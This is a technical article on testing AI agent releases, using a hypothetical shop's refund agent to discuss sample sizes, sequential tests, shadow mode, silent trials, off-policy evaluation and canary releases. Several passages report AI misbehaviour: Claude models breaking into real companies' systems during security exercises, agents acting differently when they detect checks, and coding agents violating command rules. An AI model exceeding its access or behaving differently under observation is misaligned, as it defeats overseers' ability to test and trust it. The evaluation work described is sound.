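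Mistakes by the oracle increase the number of runs needed. Suppose a model judge wrongly rejects 5% of good runs and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time then passes 88.5% of its tests (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3), and one that succeeds 80% of the time passes 82%. The measured fall is 6.5 points instead of ten, so the shop needs about 505 runs per version to detect it instead of 215. Bhardwaj recommends using rules and other repeatable checks wherever possible, and averaging several verdicts where only a model judge can assess the result.

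Testing many scenarios separately also raises the number of runs needed. If the shop runs 50 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Bhardwaj corrects for this with the standard Holm–Bonferroni method, under which the strongest of 50 results must reach a significance level of 0.1% to count. At that level, each scenario needs about 480 runs instead of 215. Pooling all the scenarios into one success rate avoids the problem, but small gains elsewhere can then hide a large drop in one kind of case. A reasonable compromise is to test the pooled rate and, separately, a few scenarios chosen in advance because failure there would do the most harm.

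### Three verdicts, and stopping early

Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail, for when the runs so far don't show whether the agent meets the requirement. Suppose the shop requires an 85% success rate and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. That is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be above or below 85%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval still extends below 85%. At the same success rate, it takes about 200 runs for the whole interval to lie above 85%, which is a pass. If the whole interval lay below 85%, the verdict would be a fail. Bhardwaj's release gate deploys a version if it passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour, blocks it if it fails, and refers it to a person if the result is inconclusive.

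The rule for regressions is less satisfactory. A new release fails only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as the one the test was designed to find. Bhardwaj presents a proof that this rule detects a fall of exactly that size with the full intended power. But when the true fall is exactly ten points, the observed fall will be smaller than ten points about half the time, as Bhardwaj acknowledges in the proof. With 215 runs per version, the release would fail about 50% of the time, be inconclusive about 40% of the time and pass about 10% of the time. The gate would still stop most such releases from being deployed immediately, provided that reviewers don't approve the inconclusive ones without scrutiny.

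Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs when the answer is obvious early. Stopping whenever the results look good is worse, because checking an ordinary statistical test repeatedly makes a misleading result more likely. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the tester check after every run while holding the error rates close to their intended levels. The tester keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other.

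When the test compares success rates of 90% and 80%, each success changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure by ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.693. Testing stops with a pass when the score reaches −2.25 and with a fail when it reaches +2.89. These limits are ln(0.10/0.95) and ln(0.90/0.05), which come from the 90% power and the 5% chance of a false alarm. Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row for a fail. An agent with a true success rate of either 90% or 80% needs about 54 runs on average, compared with 100 for a fixed-length test. Bhardwaj gives 34 for the worse agent, but the formula in the same paper produces 54. The saving of about half applies to comparisons with a known rate.

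### More runs or more scenarios?

All these formulas assume independent runs, and repeats of one scenario are not independent evidence about the shop's cases as a whole. Suppose that 5% of customers paid partly with a gift card, and that the new version always gets their refunds wrong. The shop can do 300 runs. If it picks ten real cases at random and runs each 30 times, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten involves a gift card. It would then see 300 clean runs and conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is below 1%, when it is 5%. If it instead picks 300 different cases and runs each once, it should expect about 15 gift-card cases and is almost certain to see the fault.

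Repeating a scenario adds less information the more alike its runs are. With *m* runs of each scenario and *n* runs in total, the test suite gives about as much information about the average success rate as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent runs. Here *ρ* is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every repeat of a scenario has the same result. If *ρ* is 0.5, the shop's 300 runs of ten scenarios give about as much information as 19 independent runs.

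Repeated runs measure how often the agent fails in a situation the shop already knows to be dangerous. If the new version requests a second refund after one timeout in twenty, a single run of the timeout scenario will probably miss it, while 60 runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. The shop should run a broad sample of cases once each and a few dangerous ones many times.

No one can yet tell the shop how broad the sample must be. For conventional software, engineers can measure what share of a program's lines or branches their tests execute. That reveals little about an agent, because the same code runs whether a refund is right or wrong. Huo and colleagues report that, without an accepted standard of adequacy, teams choose edge cases, draw on their knowledge of the business, sample trajectories, group similar customer queries and settle on a failure rate they can accept.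 These judgements are specific to each project, so one team's suite is hard to compare with another's. The article is a position paper and relies on a single empirical study for this point, but it does identify a real gap, since an approver has no benchmark for judging whether 200 scenarios are enough.

Bhardwaj proposes five measures to fill it: the shares of the agent's tools, paths, states, extreme input values and supported models that the tests have exercised. Tool coverage is a weak measure for the shop, because in the cracked lamp case alone the agent looks up an order, issues a refund and sends an email, using all of its tools in one run. Path coverage is more informative. A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in a run. The number of possible paths is unknown, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to account for unseen species. If testers have seen *d* different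 paths, *f*₁ of them once and *f*₂ of them twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 20 paths seen, eight of them once and four twice, the estimate is 28, so the suite has covered about 71%. Bhardwaj also asserts that tests with higher coverage find more faults, but the experiments planted no faults, so this remains unproven for agents.

Testers can also damage the agent on purpose and check whether the suite detects it. Bhardwaj's version, called mutation testing, can involve deleting an instruction from the prompt, removing a tool, putting misleading text in a tool's description or swapping the model. Before release 15 is due, the shop could delete the words "damaged items only" from the refund tool's description. If the suite still passes, either it lacks a scenario in which a customer wants money back for an undamaged item, or the agent gets that rule from somewhere else.

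### Can recorded runs replace new ones?

Bhardwaj estimates that a regression check with 50 scenarios and 100 runs of each would cost $25,000–75,000, at $5–15 a run, and presents AgentAssay, testing software meant to reduce that cost. For an agent with a 90% success rate, 100 runs per scenario is enough only if the old version's success rate is known exactly. Otherwise, the paper's own regression formula gives 215 runs of each version per scenario, which would more than double the cost. But a short refund case should cost far less than $5 to run, and a team that pools results across scenarios does not need hundreds of runs of each.

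The evaluation tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on online shopping, customer support and coding tasks. It took 7,605 runs and cost $227. In the main comparison, sequential testing stopped after 22 runs on average instead of 100, which is 78% fewer. But every run in that comparison passed. When nothing fails, a sequential test always stops after the same small number of runs, which is why the standard deviation was zero. The 78% reduction therefore applies to an agent that never fails. For one that succeeds 90% of the time, the calculation above gives a reduction of about half.

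AgentAssay also reduces each trajectory to a fingerprint of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was, and compares the average fingerprints of two versions. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour with 86% power, while pass rates detected none. Bhardwaj had introduced no regression, so these detections cannot be distinguished from false alarms. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation. A fingerprint might well help the shop notice that the new model takes more steps to reach the same refund, but it would also pick up the harmless differences that a new model is bound to introduce.

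The largest claimed saving is 100%, from checking runs that the agent has already made. This holds for some tasks. If the shop writes a new rule against refunds without a lookup, it can apply the rule to thousands of recorded trajectories without running the agent again. If it plans to cut the refund limit to $50, it can count how many past refunds the tool would have blocked. But the recordings come from release 14, so they can't show how release 15's model will respond to the same messages. Bhardwaj concedes in both the theory and the limitations that detecting a regression requires new runs of the new version, yet counts the "full system" in the results as a regression check even though it uses no new runs.

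In one of Bhardwaj's worked examples, cutting the cost of checking a support agent from $750 to $11.10 leaves little new evidence about the model up for release. The example uses old recordings for 35 of the 50 scenarios and replaces most of the other runs with runs of a cheaper model. The model up for release gets four runs in each of the remaining 15 scenarios, 60 in all. If all 60 were clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, or 100 of the shop's cases a day. The cheaper model's runs add evidence only if its failures resemble those of the expensive model, and the shop would have to test both to find out.

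For release 15, the recordings are most useful as a baseline. If the shop already has enough test runs of release 14 on the same scenarios and with the same oracle, it can use its whole testing budget on release 15.

### A release gate in use

A release gate uses test results to help decide whether to release a build. Maiorano's gate ran after every merge into the marketing assistant's main codebase, 38 times over more than 20 internal releases. It promoted a build that met all five targets and rejected one that fell below 70% of any target. The engineers decided on anything in between.

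| Measure | Needed for promotion | Rejected outright | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations in which context survived | At least 90% | Below 63% | Always 100% |
| Response time that 95% of tests stayed within | Under 15 seconds | – | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96–100% |
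| Answers citing a source where one was needed | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50–100% |

The gate promoted 36 builds and rejected two, with no intermediate decisions. The rejected builds were the first two tested, and both cited sources in only 50% of the answers that needed them, although they completed 100% of their tasks. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed (ablation). The gate would have promoted both builds without the citation measure, but removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision.

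This illustrates well why one overall success rate is not enough, but it is weak evidence for Maiorano's claim that citations predict serious faults in general. The only builds that count as severe failures are the two that the gate rejected, and it rejected them for their citations, so the ablation could hardly have come out differently. Two consecutive builds at the start of the project also can't show how often the gate would catch a fault that appeared later, and nobody planted faults to test this.

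The thresholds also don't account for chance. The early, smaller version of the suite had 59 tests, and the gate compared the raw percentage with the target. A build with a true success rate of 75% would have had about a one-in-six chance of scoring 80% or more. Three verdicts with confidence intervals would guard against that but require more runs. The extra runs need not take long. Each additional test took the assistant about six seconds, so 300 runs would have finished in about half an hour.

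The shop could copy the gate's structure but not its numbers. Maiorano based the targets on the assistant's early results and the team's expectations, and a build could fail a third of its safety tests without being rejected outright. That may be tolerable for a marketing assistant in internal testing, but hardly for an agent that pays refunds. The study followed one system for four weeks, and the person who designed the gate also evaluated it. Maiorano notes that no promoted build led to a later rejection, but those later decisions came from the same gate. The assistant had no outside customers yet, so the study had no independent record of whether the promoted builds worked well in real use.

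## What can shadow mode show?

A behavioural test suite contains only the cases its writers thought to include, in proportions they had to guess. In shadow mode, release 15 processes the messages customers are sending today, while release 14 still answers them.

### How a shadow run works

When the message about the cracked lamp arrives, the shop's software does the following:

1. It passes the message to release 14, which handles the case as usual, and sends a copy to release 15.
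2. It lets release 15 look up the order, since reading changes nothing.
3. When release 15 requests a $40 refund, it records the request and blocks the payment. If release 14 made the same request, it returns the result that release 14 got. Otherwise it makes up a confirmation, so that the run can continue. It treats emails the same way.
4. It stores the two trajectories side by side.
5. A rule, a person or another model compares them.

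Timing can spoil the second step. If release 14 refunds the lamp before release 15 looks up the order, release 15 will find that the customer already has her money and will rightly refuse a second refund. The shop therefore has to show release 15 the order as it stood when the message arrived. Saving the messages and running them later makes this harder. *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes replaying live requests to a ranking system built on a language model, out of users' sight. Each replay looks up current data, so the same request can give different results.

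The block on payments has to work every time, and telling the model it is in a test can't replace it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The shop should give the shadow copy no password for the payment or email systems, and should attempt a payment from it before the first real case arrives.

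The made-up results should also look real, because an agent may act differently if it can tell that someone is checking it. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) told an agent in its prompt that a gate might block its commands. The agent abandoned more tasks than predicted from the logs of runs without that warning.

### Real cases in real proportions

Most of the published evidence on shadow mode comes from medicine, where researchers call it a silent trial. The software makes predictions about current patients, but their doctors don't see the predictions.

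Such trials show how common each kind of case is in practice. In 2020, researchers silently ran a model that predicts from chest X-rays which COVID-19 patients will get worse. Of the 375 examinations, 10.1% came from patients who got worse, compared with 20.3% in the test set, according to *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*. When fewer patients get worse, a larger share of a model's alarms are false. If a model caught 80% of the patients who get worse and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, about half of its alarms would be right in the test set, but fewer than a third in the hospital.

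Silent trials also expose faults in how data reaches the model. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants' ultrasound images. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random blocked kidney above a random unblocked one, was 0.90 on held-out images from its original dataset. On 523 kidneys in the silent trial, the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the model marked every kidney as blocked.

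The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones included PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. The team had first suspected that the new patients were too young, or that too many of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but correcting for age and side had barely helped. A retrained model later scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial with new patients. The original test could not have revealed the fault, because its images came from the same files as the training images.

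Most drops are smaller. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than on past records. Possible causes included changes in the patients and reliance on data that seemed available in the archive but was missing when the models ran live. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision to deploy on the silent-trial results.

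Few researchers have published silent trials of language-model agents. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran for three months in 2025. The system reads doctors' notes and labels six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. For current side effects, its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 on past notes to 0.72 on 884 new ones. The team attributes the fall to changes in how doctors wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

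This pattern is common but not well measured. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, only some of them silent trials, and found that strong results on past data often did not last in new settings. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a separate review of silent trials, which found no formal guidelines and wide variation in how researchers ran them. Some trials used measures of little clinical value, and others did not report how the model performed in the clinic. A hospital or a shop can therefore meet a requirement for "a silent trial" with very weak evidence.

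Even a well-run silent trial suits a predictor better than an agent, because an agent's actions are supposed to affect what happens next. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at a London children's hospital, where a model predicted how long 1,052 heart patients would stay and the researchers compared its predictions with the actual stays. Nobody saw the predictions, so they could not affect the stays.

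Shadow mode has the same difficulty in driver assistance. If the software would have braked where the driver did not, no recording can show how the car behind would have reacted. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) names Tesla as the first company to propose shadow mode on mass-produced cars, to select useful data. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) cites research on using silent testing to assess the safety of automated vehicles, but public results are scarce. Tesla's use of shadow mode is therefore better evidence that the method finds unusual situations than that it can support a sign-off.

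### When the new version takes a different step

Suppose that on Monday release 14 asks a customer for a photograph of her broken lamp, and she sends one on Tuesday. Release 15, running in shadow mode and prompted to settle cases in one reply where possible, would have paid on Monday, so her photograph answers a question it never asked. In another case, release 15 asks a question that release 14 did not. The customer never sees it, so nobody knows whether she would have answered, misunderstood or given up.

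Such a split is more likely in longer cases. If release 15 matches each recorded step with probability *q*, and steps are independent, it stays on the recorded path for *H* steps with probability *q*^*H*.

| Chance of matching each step | Still on the path after 4 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

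Ten steps is a realistic length for an agent's run. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 68% of the agents studied run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

Changing the model can make an agent's actions diverge from the recorded run much sooner. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task, restored the environment to that point and had a different model continue. When the swap came early, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of runs. On average, only 3–8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference. Some of this was ordinary variation, since the first action also differed in 35% of runs when the smaller model continued its own work and in 6% when the larger one did.

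These figures probably overstate the problem for the shop. Gonuguntla used two small models on programming tasks and counted even trivial differences in the text of a command. The shop's agent has three tools, and two lookups of the same order are equivalent however the agent words them. But Zhao and colleagues also found that a new model reproduced none of 99 recorded runs, so the shop should measure its own rate. To do that, it can give release 15 the history recorded before each of release 14's steps and ask only for the next step.

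The shop can still judge the first step where release 15 differs, because everything before that step really happened, but it can't know what would have happened afterward. If release 15 requests $90 for the undamaged chair, that is a mistake whatever the customer would have written next.

Zhao and colleagues sort recorded runs by what the new version would have done. If it would have acted as recorded throughout, the recorded outcome applies to it too. If it would have ended the run, the organisation has to state in advance how it values that ending. If it would have continued differently, the outcome can only be estimated as a range. In the ten-step example, release 15 departs from the recorded actions in 65% of cases. Even if it made no mistake in the other 35%, its overall failure rate could be anything from 0% to 65%. The shop may be able to narrow that range by judging the first different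 step in each case.

### Simulating the missing responses

The shop can narrow that range by continuing the run in a simulated environment. Zhao and colleagues tried this on a coding agent with a new gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. From 7,200 recorded runs, they could conclude only that the agent would break the rules in 10% to 45% of runs. They then restored the saved state at each refusal and ran the agent from there. This gave an estimate of 15.8%, compared with 16.5% in live runs.

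The saved state affects how often an agent commits violations. In another of their experiments, a second agent took over work from a first. The second agent's violation rate was 11.5% in the live relay, about 11.8% when it started from the files the first agent had left, and 17.8% when it started in a clean environment.

The shop can save the state of its order database, but a language model would have to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. This bias would make the new line in release 15's prompt look better than it is, because a customer who explains everything in her first message is easy to satisfy in one reply.

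The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Using the same simulator for both releases removes only the error that affects both equally.

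### Reweighting the recorded cases

Off-policy evaluation is another approach, from statistics, that uses records of an old way of making decisions to judge a new one. *AI as an intervention* recommends it alongside silent trials for medical AI. The best-known method, importance weighting, gives more weight to recorded cases that the new version would have been likely to produce.

Let *R* be the score of a finished case, for example 1 if the refund was right and 0 if not. When the score comes only at the end, the formula that Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, use becomes

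estimated success rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = ∏ₜ [*π*₁₅(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / *π*₁₄(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)].

Here *n* is the number of recorded cases, and *π*₁₅(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) is the probability that release 15 takes the recorded step *a*ₜ after the history *h*ₜ. The weight *w*ᵢ is the product of these ratios over all the steps of case *i*.

Suppose release 14 refunds immediately half the time and otherwise asks for a photograph, while release 15 would refund immediately 90% of the time. Each recorded immediate refund then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each photograph request counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The average weight is 1, so the estimate is right on average.

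Multiplying the ratios across steps makes the weights vary widely. The average squared ratio in this example is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. For ten independent steps of this kind, the average squared weight is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141, so the variance of the weights is about 140. A few cases with very large weights dominate the estimate, and a day's 2,000 cases give only about as much information as 2,000/141, or 14, equally weighted cases. With 20 steps, they give less than one such case would. Guo and colleagues prove that the error can grow as fast as 2^*H*.

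Later methods help in some settings. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) describes a method that estimates how often the new version would reach each state, which avoids the long product. It works best when many runs pass through the same states, but customers' conversations rarely do. Guo and colleagues show that fewer steps matter if a change affects only one short routine, but Release 15 changes the model, which could affect every step.

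A more basic problem for the shop is that Release 14 runs at temperature zero, so it almost always takes the same step in the same situation. If it never refunds without a photograph, the records contain no such refunds to reweight. The method also needs both models' probabilities for every step, which many providers do not supply.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested importance weighting on language-model agents. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The method's ranking of agents had an average correlation of −0.61 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order. A simulator trained on the recorded runs reached 0.82. But most of the rankings covered only five versions of one agent, which the team had made worse by adding random actions. A correct ranking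 also does not give a failure rate, so for release 15 such a simulator might help choose between candidate prompts, but it could not show that refund mistakes stay below 1%.

### When the old version is wrong

The rate at which the two versions agree in a shadow run is a poor measure of whether release 15 is correct, because it treats release 14's actions as the correct answers. If release 14 gets 5% of cases wrong, a perfect release 15 would disagree with it in 5% of cases. If both versions respond to a timeout by requesting a second refund, their shared mistake counts as agreement.

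High agreement can also come from easy cases. Gonuguntla used separate recorded runs of each model to predict the result of switching models midway through a run. The predictions were right 97–100% of the time because almost every run failed. In the five cases where either the predicted or actual result was a success, every prediction was wrong. Five cases is a small sample, but the problem could not be seen from the overall agreement rate alone.

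It is better to have people judge the disagreements without knowing which release produced which result. Suppose the releases differ in 160 of a day's 2,000 cases, in ways that a reviewer can judge. Reviewers find that only release 15 was right in 80 of these and only release 14 in 60, with no difference in quality in the other 20. Cases that both handled equally well or badly don't affect the difference, so release 15 is ahead by 20 cases in 2,000, or one percentage point. The standard error is about √(80 + 60), or 12 cases, which gives a 95% interval from 3 cases worse to 43 better. One day of results is not quite enough to show an improvement, but it makes a large regression in these cases unlikely. To estimate how often release 15 is wrong overall, reviewers also need to read a sample of the cases where the releases agree.

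Human reviewers are an imperfect reference too. In the trial by Gallifant and colleagues, the system's severity ratings for side effects matched human review on only 62% of notes. But in a separate part of the study, unaided reviewers often disagreed with each other about severity, so some of the mismatches may be human errors. Releases can also be checked against written rules, which don't depend on the old system or a reviewer's opinion. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's choices with doctors' and also audited them against explicit prescribing rules. The shop could check both releases against its refund policy in the same way.

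### Costs and privacy

Shadow mode means paying for a second model run on every case. Gallifant and colleagues' system cost about two cents a note. At that price, shadowing all 2,000 cases would cost the shop $40 a day. Reviewing 160 disagreements at three minutes each would take eight hours, so the reviewers are likely to cost more than the model. The shop could shadow a random tenth of its cases, but it would wait ten times as long to see the same number of rare cases.

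Each shadow run also makes another copy of a customer's messages and order history. If release 15 used a different provider, that provider would receive the data even though it had no part in serving the customer. Zhao and colleagues warn that step-by-step records and saved states can contain personal data, and they work out which fields an organisation can remove without losing the evidence it needs. Timing is one field worth keeping, because without it nobody can tell whether a mistake came before or after a new limit would have stopped the run.

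The shop needs the same care when it turns a shadow case into a permanent test. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public services, uses scenarios written by its researchers because a scenario built from live records is as sensitive as the records themselves. The shop can keep the structure of a difficult case, such as a part payment by gift card followed by a timeout, and invent the customer, the order and the wording.

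## What can a canary release show?

A canary release can show how customers respond to release 15, because a few of them get real emails and refunds from it while release 14 serves the rest. Shadow mode cannot show this, because customers never see release 15's replies. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for the engineers who keep online services running, calls the new version the canary and the old one the control.

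A new model often does worse than the one it replaces. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had swapped the model in a live system, 45% said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the old model.

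### Who gets the new version, and who can stop it

To assign customers at random, the shop can compute a hash from each customer's number and the name of the release, convert the hash to a number from 0 to 99, and send customers who get 0 to 4 to release 15. About 5% of customers then get the new version, and each of them gets it every time. Because the release name is part of the hash, a different 5% will take the risk with the next release.

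Assigning each message separately would mix the two versions within a case. In a case with four customer messages, there would be a 19% chance that release 15 answered at least one, and its answer would affect what release 14 had to deal with next. Separate assignment would also expose more people to a fault. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that misrouting that year affected at most 16% of requests, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, encountered it at least once. Keeping each customer on one version has a drawback too, because customers assigned to a faulty version encounter the same fault repeatedly.

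The shop then chooses what to compare. Google recommends ranking measures by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping no more than about a dozen. The shop might count wrong refunds, reopened cases, failed payments and transfers to staff. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds alerts for leaked data and unusual patterns of tool calls. The shop needs to calculate each measure separately for each version. If release 14 gets 1% of refunds wrong and release 15 gets 2% wrong, the shop's daily total rises only from 20 to 21, which nobody would notice.

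The rules for ending the canary must be set before it starts, or whoever wants the release will be tempted to explain away a bad result. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) lists the usual outcomes as rolling forward, rolling back or alerting a person. The shop could withdraw release 15 after one double refund or leaked address, or if wrong refunds are clearly more frequent. It could expand the release if they are not and enough cases have passed, and otherwise hold it at 5%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that a canary needs an explicit authority to stop it, and that the new version must not change itself while the canary runs. The shop's agent breaks the second condition because it writes its own long-term memory. The shop can either freeze that memory during the canary or accept that it is testing the agent and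 its growing memory together.

Google also suggests expanding the canary in stages. The first stage is very small and is used only to detect obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages are large enough to measure subtler effects.

### Why both versions have to run at once

The shop could instead switch everyone to release 15 and compare this week with last week. Google calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measure. If the switch happens a week before Christmas, more parcels arrive broken, more buyers are new, and more of them ask for refunds on gifts that somebody else paid for. If wrong refunds double, the cause could be the release or the season. A control group running in the same week faces the same seasonal conditions and the same delays at the payment company, so a difference between randomly assigned groups points to the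 release.

Even with a concurrent control, a canary release can't show that its result will last. A comparison in December shows which release was better on December's cases, but that may not hold in January, when more customers return presents. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary methods have had little formal study for models whose live data are shifting.

The comparison can also miss a problem that affects both versions. If the payment system starts to time out and both versions respond by paying twice, the difference between them is zero. Google therefore advises checking metrics against absolute limits as well as comparing the versions.

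### How many cases, and how many days

Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise in wrong refunds from 1% to 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. If the control group has *k* times as many cases as the canary, the canary needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*k*] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

cases, where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. With 5% of traffic, *k* is 19 and *n* is about 1,600. The canary gets 100 cases a day, so this takes 16 days. A version of the test that pools the two groups to estimate the variation needs only about 1,050 cases, or 11 days, but the longer figure is the safer one to plan with.

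| Share on release 15 | Canary cases needed | Days | Extra wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,550 | 77 | 15 |
| 5% | 1,600 | 16 | 16 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 8 | 16 |
| 25% | 1,800 | 4 | 18 |
| 50% | 2,300 | 2 | 23 |

The last column hardly changes, because it takes roughly the same number of mistakes to reveal a fault of a given size, however fast they arrive. A small share gives the shop time to react, which matters most when a fault is severe or evidence arrives slowly. But if the share is too small, the canary may not finish in time. A 1% canary begun in early December would still be running on 22 January, when the shop loses its control group because the provider retires release 14's model.

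Common advice is to run a much shorter canary. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic and watching for 24–48 hours. At the shop, that is between 100 and 400 cases. By the same formula, 100 cases would reveal a doubling of wrong refunds about 10% of the time, and 400 cases about 28% of the time. Two days is enough to find a release that fails one customer in five, and a company with many more cases could learn far more in that time.

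The calculation also depends on knowing which refunds were wrong. At three minutes a case, reviewing all 2,000 cases would take 100 hours a day. The shop could instead review the canary's 100 cases and a random 100 from the control group, without telling reviewers which version handled each case. That would take ten hours a day, but the smaller control group raises the required sample to 2,300 cases per version, or 23 days.

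A model judge could reduce the amount of human checking by selecting which cases people review. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, warn against skipping cases where the judge's confidence is high, because one confident mistake can distort the whole estimate. In their experiments, a standard method that rarely checks such cases needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own method compares both versions' answers to the same prompts, so it suits a test suite or a shadow run better than a canary, where each customer gets answers from only one version.

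### Looking at the results every day

The shop will probably look at the results of a 16-day canary before it ends, but a standard statistical test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the shop runs it once. If the shop tests every day and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 23%. If it kept testing forever, a false alarm would be certain (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015, *Always Valid Inference*).

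Netflix had false alarms because its developers kept repeating tests designed for a single use. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two conventional tests raised 57 and 64 false alarms, while a sequential test raised none. On real canaries, the sequential test took 11 seconds to find a bug that stopped videos from playing and 65 seconds to find a delay in starting them. The earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more.

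Those speeds depend on Netflix's volume of traffic. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, so it can detect when a few viewers wait far longer even though the average stays the same, but it needs many observations. Even for a single check of the data, the formula in the Netflix paper requires about 88,000 observations per version to measure a difference to within one percentage point. At 100 cases a day, the shop would wait more than two years.

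The shop needs a test designed for a few yes-or-no events. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) compares how many errors each version produces, which works even if the overall rate rises and falls during the day. Zhou and colleagues describe sequential tests as a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The simple test below combines the two ideas for the shop.

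If the two releases are equally good, release 15 will make 5% of all wrong refunds, since it handles 5% of cases. If it makes wrong refunds at twice the rate of release 14, its share will be 2 in every 21, or 9.5%. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 9.5/5, or about 1.90, for each wrong refund from release 15, and by 90.5/95, or about 0.95, for each one from release 14. If release 15 is no worse than release 14, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check the stake after every refund and withdraw release 15 if it reaches 20.

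Five wrong refunds from release 15 and no more than four from release 14 are enough. If release 15 is twice as bad, the stake takes about nine days on average to reach 20. If it gets 20% of refunds wrong, the test will usually stop it on the first day. This is Wald's sequential test without a limit for passing, so a stake that stays low does not prove that the releases are equally good. Suppose release 15 makes 16 wrong refunds in 1,600 cases, the same rate as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%, and after full release the upper end would mean 12 more wrong refunds per day. The approver has to decide whether that is tolerable.

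### Canaries of agents in practice

The most detailed account comes from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bank starts new versions of its support agents on 1–5% of traffic. Nubank launched ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, each at 1% before expanding. Satisfaction, measured in surveys as the share of enthusiastic customers minus the share of unhappy ones, rose by up to 37 points. The share of customers who needed no human help rose by 29 percentage points.

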